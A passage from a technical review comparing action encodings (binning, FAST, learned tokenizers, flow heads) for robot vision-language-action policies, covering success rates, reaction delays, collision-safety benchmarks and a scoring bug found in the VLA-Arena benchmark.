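A token policy also provides a probability for each choice, which might help detect trouble before the arm moves. With binning, the share of probability that a mask removes is a useful signal. In the five-bin example, the mask removed 65%, so the policy would probably have hit the glass without the mask.

Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, does not account for the distance between bins. A policy that splits its probability equally between two neighbouring bins has the same entropy as one that splits it equally between a full advance and a full retreat, but the standard deviation of the plug's displacement is 0.1 mm in the first case and 25 mm in the second. A monitor for a binned policy should therefore measure uncertainty in millimetres.

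TokenPB, the method of Zhao and colleagues that picks the best of 16 chunks from a flow head, scores each chunk by its average log-probability,

score = (1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*cᵢ* | *o*, *c*₁, …, *cᵢ*₋₁),

where *c*₁ to *c_L* are the tokens that encode the chunk. Across three models, this raised success by an average of 17.1 percentage points on familiar real tasks and 16.4 points with unfamiliar instructions and arrangements of objects. The score evidently helps to rank actions even outside the training data.

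However, the score measures how likely a demonstrator would be to act this way, not how safe the action is. Zhao and colleagues' theory assumes that actions more common in demonstrations are also more useful. Emergency retreats are rare in demonstrations, so a monitor that blocked improbable actions might block them. The method also always selects one of the 16 candidates, even if all of them would hit something.

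The average log-probability can also hide a single bad token. A chunk with 29 tokens at a probability of 0.9 and one at 0.001 averages −0.33, which is higher than the −0.36 of a chunk whose 30 tokens all have a probability of 0.7. In FAST, the improbable token could encode −6 instead of 6. A warning system should therefore check the least likely token as well as the average.

A flow head has no token probabilities, but the software can sample several action chunks and compare them. If the chunks differ widely, the policy may be unsure, or there may just be two good ways around an obstacle. Another option is a critic, a separate network trained to rate chunks. *Guided Action Flow* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to guide the sampling of SmolVLA's flow head without retraining the policy. Unlike token probabilities, a critic can learn to predict collisions directly, but only if its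 training data include collisions or near misses that are penalized.

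## Direct comparisons of the encodings

The clearest way to measure the effect of an action encoding is to train the same network on the same demonstrations several times, changing only the encoding. Several groups have done this and reached different conclusions about FAST.

Pertsch and colleagues ran most of their tests on π0, whose vision-language backbone has 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on one-second chunks of actions encoded with bins, FAST or an FSQ codebook. FAST matched or beat the codebook, especially on dexterous real-robot tasks, while the model trained with bins failed at table clearing and shirt folding. FAST also greatly improved shirt folding with OpenVLA's 7-billion-parameter backbone, so its advantage over bins doesn't depend on one network.

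The same paper compares the FAST and flow versions of π0. On the two datasets with less than 50 hours, LIBERO and shirt folding, they performed about equally. On table clearing, the FAST version needed a third of the training steps. On DROID, the flow version often failed to follow its instructions, which is a safety concern because people nearby can't predict what the arm will do. After training on π0's full dataset, the two versions performed about equally, even at folding laundry from a basket, and the FAST version had used a fifth of the GPU time. However, the flow version generates actions with an extra network of 300 million parameters, so the two differ in more than their encoding.

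### The same test with small policies

In the *OAT* paper, Liu and colleagues used one transformer architecture for every encoding and ran 250 simulated trials per task. Zhan and colleagues did much the same with a four-layer transformer and mostly 50 demonstrations per task. In both studies, the policy predicted 32 steps and the robot executed 16. These are the success rates in percent:

| Encoding | LIBERO (Liu) | RoboMimic (Liu) | MetaWorld (Liu) | RoboCasa (Liu) | LIBERO (Zhan) | MetaWorld (Zhan) | RoboCasa (Zhan) |
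|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 14.4 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 27.7 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 40.1 |
| FAST | 23.0 | 24.0 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 4.6 |
| QueST | 48.2 | 66.9 | 17.9 | 52.3 | 65.5 | 22.9 | 52.7 |
| OAT, 8 tokens | 56.3 | 73.1 | 24.4 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 29.9 | 53.6 |
| ReAT, 8 tokens | – | – | – | – | 71.2 | 31.7 | 55.9 |
| Diffusion | 36.6 | 67.1 | 19.3 | 54.0 | 67.9 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

Binning beats FAST on three of Liu and colleagues' four benchmarks, and by 40% to 5% on Zhan and colleagues' version of RoboCasa. The FAST paper found that FAST beats binning.

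The diffusion policy and the learned codebooks score closer to each other, and their ranking changes between studies. On LIBERO, diffusion trails QueST by 12 points in one study and leads it by 2 in the other. Its success rate rises from 37% to 68% between the studies. The choice of tasks may explain some of this, but training details evidently matter about as much as the encoding. In each study, the group's own method also comes first on every benchmark, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one encoding is better.

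Liu and colleagues also trained a real arm on 200 demonstrations each of putting a ball in a cup and stacking cups, with 20 trials per task:

| Encoding | Ball in cup | Stacking cups |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | 4 | 8 |
| FAST | 8 | 6 |
| QueST | 11 | 8 |
| OAT, 8 tokens | 16 | 16 |
| Diffusion | 14 | 11 |

OAT's lead over diffusion could be chance, even for the cups (*p* = 0.18 by Fisher's exact test). The paper also says that FAST showed "unstable, overly aggressive behavior" on this arm. This direct observation of worrying motion from a token policy is more relevant to safety, but the paper gives no speeds or forces. It also reports that FAST did not decode consistently in these trials, so the motion may have come from the decoder's fallback as much as from wrong tokens.

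### Why FAST's results vary so much

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained VLA, G0.5, with each tokenizer, using the same recipe. They didn't include bins or a flow head. The table shows success rates in percent over 2,000 LIBERO episodes and 480 SimplerEnv episodes. The last column comes from a separate LIBERO test in which simulated time kept passing while the model computed.

| Tokenizer | LIBERO | SimplerEnv | LIBERO with running clock |
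|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 92.8 | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| X-Tokenizer | 88.8 | 83.3 | 60.6 |
| ActionCodec | 95.1 | 64.4 | 84.5 |
| OAT, at ActionCodec2's token rate | 96.4 | 19.0 | 87.2 |
| ActionCodec2, general-purpose version | 96.7 | 91.9 | 91.0 |

On LIBERO's long tasks, which Zhan and colleagues also used, G0.5 with FAST succeeded in 91% of episodes, while the small policy with FAST succeeded in 21%. FAST can therefore work well on these tasks, so its low scores elsewhere must depend on something besides the transform.

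One likely cause is decoding failure. The small bucket-stacking policy, trained on few demonstrations, generated mostly undecodable sequences, whereas one fully fine-tuned π0-FAST checkpoint almost never generated any. A large pretrained model may be better at producing the right number of coefficients. Dong and colleagues also raised FAST's scores by repairing invalid sequences.

Chunk length probably contributes too. At LIBERO's 20 Hz, a 32-step chunk lasts 1.6 seconds instead of the recommended one second, and Zhan and colleagues needed about 51 FAST tokens for it rather than the usual 30 or so. On RoboCasa, with 12 action dimensions, they needed 72, and FAST had its worst result there. More tokens mean more chances of a miscount. Nobody has varied model size, chunk length and repair one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. Running the small policy with repaired sequences would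 be an easy first step.

OAT also fell from 96% on LIBERO to 19% on SimplerEnv, whose scenes don't appear in the training data. This fits the earlier concern that learned codes fail on unfamiliar motions. The drop is too large to dismiss, even though the result comes from the developers of a competing tokenizer.

Dong and colleagues also ran 50 trials per policy on a real Franka arm in unfamiliar scenes and counted how many of each task's milestones the robot completed. FAST averaged 50.8%, X-Tokenizer 52.8% and the general-purpose ActionCodec2 73.9%.

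### How far the arm moves before it can react

Most simulated benchmarks pause the world while the model computes, so a slow policy loses nothing. In the running-clock test, the robot received zero motion whenever it ran out of commands, and FAST's success fell from 93% to 36%. Near people, the same delay is also a distance. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers half a millimetre per millisecond:

| Model | Encoding | Delay | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
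|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Pertsch and colleagues) | flow head | 100 ms | 50 mm |
| π0 (Pertsch and colleagues) | FAST | 750 ms | 375 mm |
| Small policy (Zhan and colleagues) | diffusion head | 24 ms | 12 mm |
| Small policy (Zhan and colleagues) | binning | 381 ms | 190 mm |
| Small policy (Zhan and colleagues) | FAST | 98 ms | 49 mm |
| Small policy (Zhan and colleagues) | ReAT, 8 tokens | 24 ms | 12 mm |
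| G0.5 (Dong and colleagues) | FAST | 607 ms | 304 mm |
| G0.5 (Dong and colleagues) | X-Tokenizer | 467 ms | 234 mm |
| G0.5 (Dong and colleagues) | ActionCodec2, three versions | 29 to 66 ms | 15 to 33 mm |

The 2025 gap between FAST and the flow head comes from how much computation each needs. FAST usually runs a 2-billion-parameter language model 30 to 60 times per chunk, while the flow head runs its 300-million-parameter network 10 times.

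With a full-sized VLA, FAST still took 607 ms in 2026. Zhan and colleagues measured 98 ms that year, but they used a tiny policy and timed it by replaying valid token sequences from demonstrations, which leaves out any sequence that runs on too long. Other encodings achieved real speed-ups by using fewer tokens. ReAT and OAT need eight per chunk, and ActionCodec2 needs about nine per second of motion and releases each action as soon as its tokens are complete. Discrete encodings are therefore not inherently slow, although binning and FAST are.

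The distances in the table assume that the arm keeps moving while the model computes. If the arm waits instead, a slow model delays it, but it doesn't move during the delay. It can still hit something, because it executes part of each chunk without a new image. Suppose a hand appears just after the camera takes an image, and the robot then executes 8 steps at 15 Hz, as the DROID policy sometimes did. At 0.5 m/s, the arm travels 267 mm before the camera takes another image, whichever encoding the model uses.

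If the arm keeps moving while the model computes, the distance it covers in that time must be added. With the flow head, which takes 100 ms, the arm travels a total of 317 mm before it can respond to the hand. FAST would need longer chunks to keep the arm moving during its longer delay. If the robot executed 12 steps between images, it would travel 775 mm before it could respond. Braking from 0.5 m/s at Franka's acceleration limit adds only 14 mm.

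A safety filter that checks each command runs without waiting for the model, so the model's delay matters mainly for hazards that the filter misses, and the filters in the earlier section missed quite a few.

Encodings that describe one time step at a time also let a policy use new measurements while it is still generating a chunk. Dong and colleagues fed the policy new measurements after every executed action. When objects moved at 0.18 to 0.30 m/s, the robot grasped them in 46% of episodes, compared with 28% when the policy received measurements only at the start of each chunk. When random forces pushed the gripper, the figures were 94% and 87%. FAST can't use measurements that arrive partway through a chunk, and neither can a flow head that generates the whole chunk at once. Bins can in principle, but they are slow to generate. The measurements of moving objects came straight from the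 simulator, though, and a real robot would have to get them from its cameras.

### Safety scores by action head

LIBERO-Safety, the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, counts an episode as successful only if the robot finishes the task without breaking any safety constraint. The constraints cover forbidden contact and, in some tasks, excessive gripper force. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the same collision-free demonstrations and ran 150 trials for each type of task and difficulty level. These are the averages over three difficulty levels for the two avoidance tasks, and over all four physical task types:

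| Model | Action head | Avoiding clutter | Avoiding hands holding objects | All physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | bins | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | 49% | 52% | 54% |
| π0 | flow | 4% | 3% | 15% |
| π0.5 | flow | 59% | 55% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.5 | flow | 49% | 51% | 53% |

The type of action head does not determine the safety score. π0.5, which has a flow head, does better than OpenVLA, which uses bins, but π0 also has a flow head and does worse than OpenVLA at both kinds of avoidance. The gap between π0 and π0.5 is nearly as large as the gap between OpenVLA and π0.5.

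OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT come closest to a direct comparison because they share a pretrained model. But besides changing the action encoding, OpenVLA-OFT generates all its outputs in parallel and predicts several actions at a time, so its higher score could come from any of these changes.

The score also doesn't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. An arm that never got near its target would score zero without hurting anyone. On the hardest version of the task with hands, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of trials and collided in 10%. Most of its failures were harmless, such as hesitating until time ran out or picking up the wrong object.

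### The scoring defect in VLA-Arena

VLA-Arena should be able to distinguish unsafe behavior from incompetence, because it measures safety cost separately from success rate. In November 2026, Jiang showed that its released software miscalculates this cost. It adds 10 units for each listed object that has fallen over by the end of an episode, but it often counts objects that nothing has touched.

Jiang found this by running the benchmark with a robot that never moved. The released version recorded 1,352 of 1,560 teapots as fallen, and all 1,950 objects in the tests with static obstacles. The current version, from July 2026, flagged none of the 5,720 objects in the same trials.

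The false falls have two causes. In the tests with moving obstacles, the software records each teapot's orientation when the scene resets, then replaces the scene with a stored one in which the teapot faces another way. The check counts this difference as a fall. It also reads the four numbers that describe the orientation in the wrong order, so it is triggered by a turn of 11° rather than 29°. In the tests with static obstacles, the recorded positions are about 7 cm too high, so the objects settle as the episode begins, and any drop of more than 5 cm counts as a fall.

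The software also penalizes successful attempts for falls that never happened, while failed attempts get no fall penalty. On the easiest level with moving obstacles, this adds an average of 6.85 units to the penalty for each success.

Jiang recorded 500 episodes of π0 and 600 of SmolVLA on that level and scored the same recordings with both versions:

| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 36% |
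| Released version: cost per success | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Released version: cost per failure | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Released version: average cost** | **6.4** | **3.9** |
| Current version: cost per success | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Current version: cost per failure | 7.0 | 23.7 |
| **Current version: average cost** | **1.1** | **15.3** |

For identical robot behavior, SmolVLA looks safer under the released version, while π0 looks much safer under the current one. Without the cost for falls, the two policies' total costs under the released version are nearly equal. To check the explanation, Jiang used the motionless robot and each policy's number of successes to predict the false costs on the next difficulty level. The observed false costs were within 8% of the prediction for all three policies tested.

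Both π0 and SmolVLA have flow heads, so encoding does not explain their reversal. But OpenVLA-OFT, which uses regression, and SmolVLA also swapped order on average cost. A reader of the released scores could easily have credited the flow head with a safety advantage that came from a bug.

The current version isn't a validated measure of safety either. Nearly all of SmolVLA's cost comes from failed episodes, which last 300 steps instead of about 100, so contact charges have more time to build up. Some of that cost reflects real events, since an obstacle had moved more than 2 cm or tilted by at least 30° in 79% of the SmolVLA episodes that only the current version charged for contact. Jiang asked two instances of a language model to judge 280 short clips, but this didn't settle whether the charges match unsafe behaviour.

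Of the 30 entries on the public leaderboard, 26 fit a numerical pattern that the released version always produces, though this doesn't prove that they came from that version. The version that users install by default still contains the faulty check. LIBERO-Safety contains an identical function, but Jiang did not establish whether LIBERO-Safety's scoring ever uses it.

The defect may also affect the earlier comparison between ActionPiece and π0.5, in which ActionPiece had the higher cost around moving obstacles, 21.2 to 8.8. If those scores came from the released version, some of the difference is false. Only two of the five tasks involve teapots, and a success can incur at most 20 units for falls, so the false cost averages at most 8 units. Subtracting all 8 from ActionPiece's score and nothing from π0.5's would still leave ActionPiece with the higher cost. However, the current version also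 counts contact differently, so rescoring the recordings could reverse the order.

### Comparisons that change too much at once

Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared four policies on the same two-armed robot. π0 adapted best to new objects and layouts, and ACT, a small policy without language input, was the most stable in familiar settings. It would be a mistake to credit their action heads:

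| Policy | Action output | Starting point | Training data | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | regression | from scratch | one task | 3,000 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | pretrained, 7 billion parameters | all tasks | 160,000 |
| RDT-1B | diffusion | pretrained, 1 billion parameters | all tasks | 200,000 |
| π0 | flow | pretrained, about 3 billion parameters | one task | 30,000 |

All four also produce continuous actions, so the study doesn't test tokens. The safety scores above don't isolate the effect of the action head either, because the models also differ in backbone and pretraining.

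The controlled comparisons use the same or nearly the same network and data for each encoding. They report success, task progress and delay, but not collisions, contact force or protective stops. The real-time chunking trials did report protective stops, but every method in them used the same flow head. None of these studies therefore isolates the effect of the encoding on safety.

Most of the pieces for such a test already exist. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned one VLA with several tokenizers, and LIBERO-Safety logs collisions and jerk. Researchers could add a binned version and a flow head, then run all the versions on that benchmark without pausing the simulation while the model computes. This would show whether the encoding changes how often the robot hits something. Measuring contact forces and protective stops would still require a real arm.
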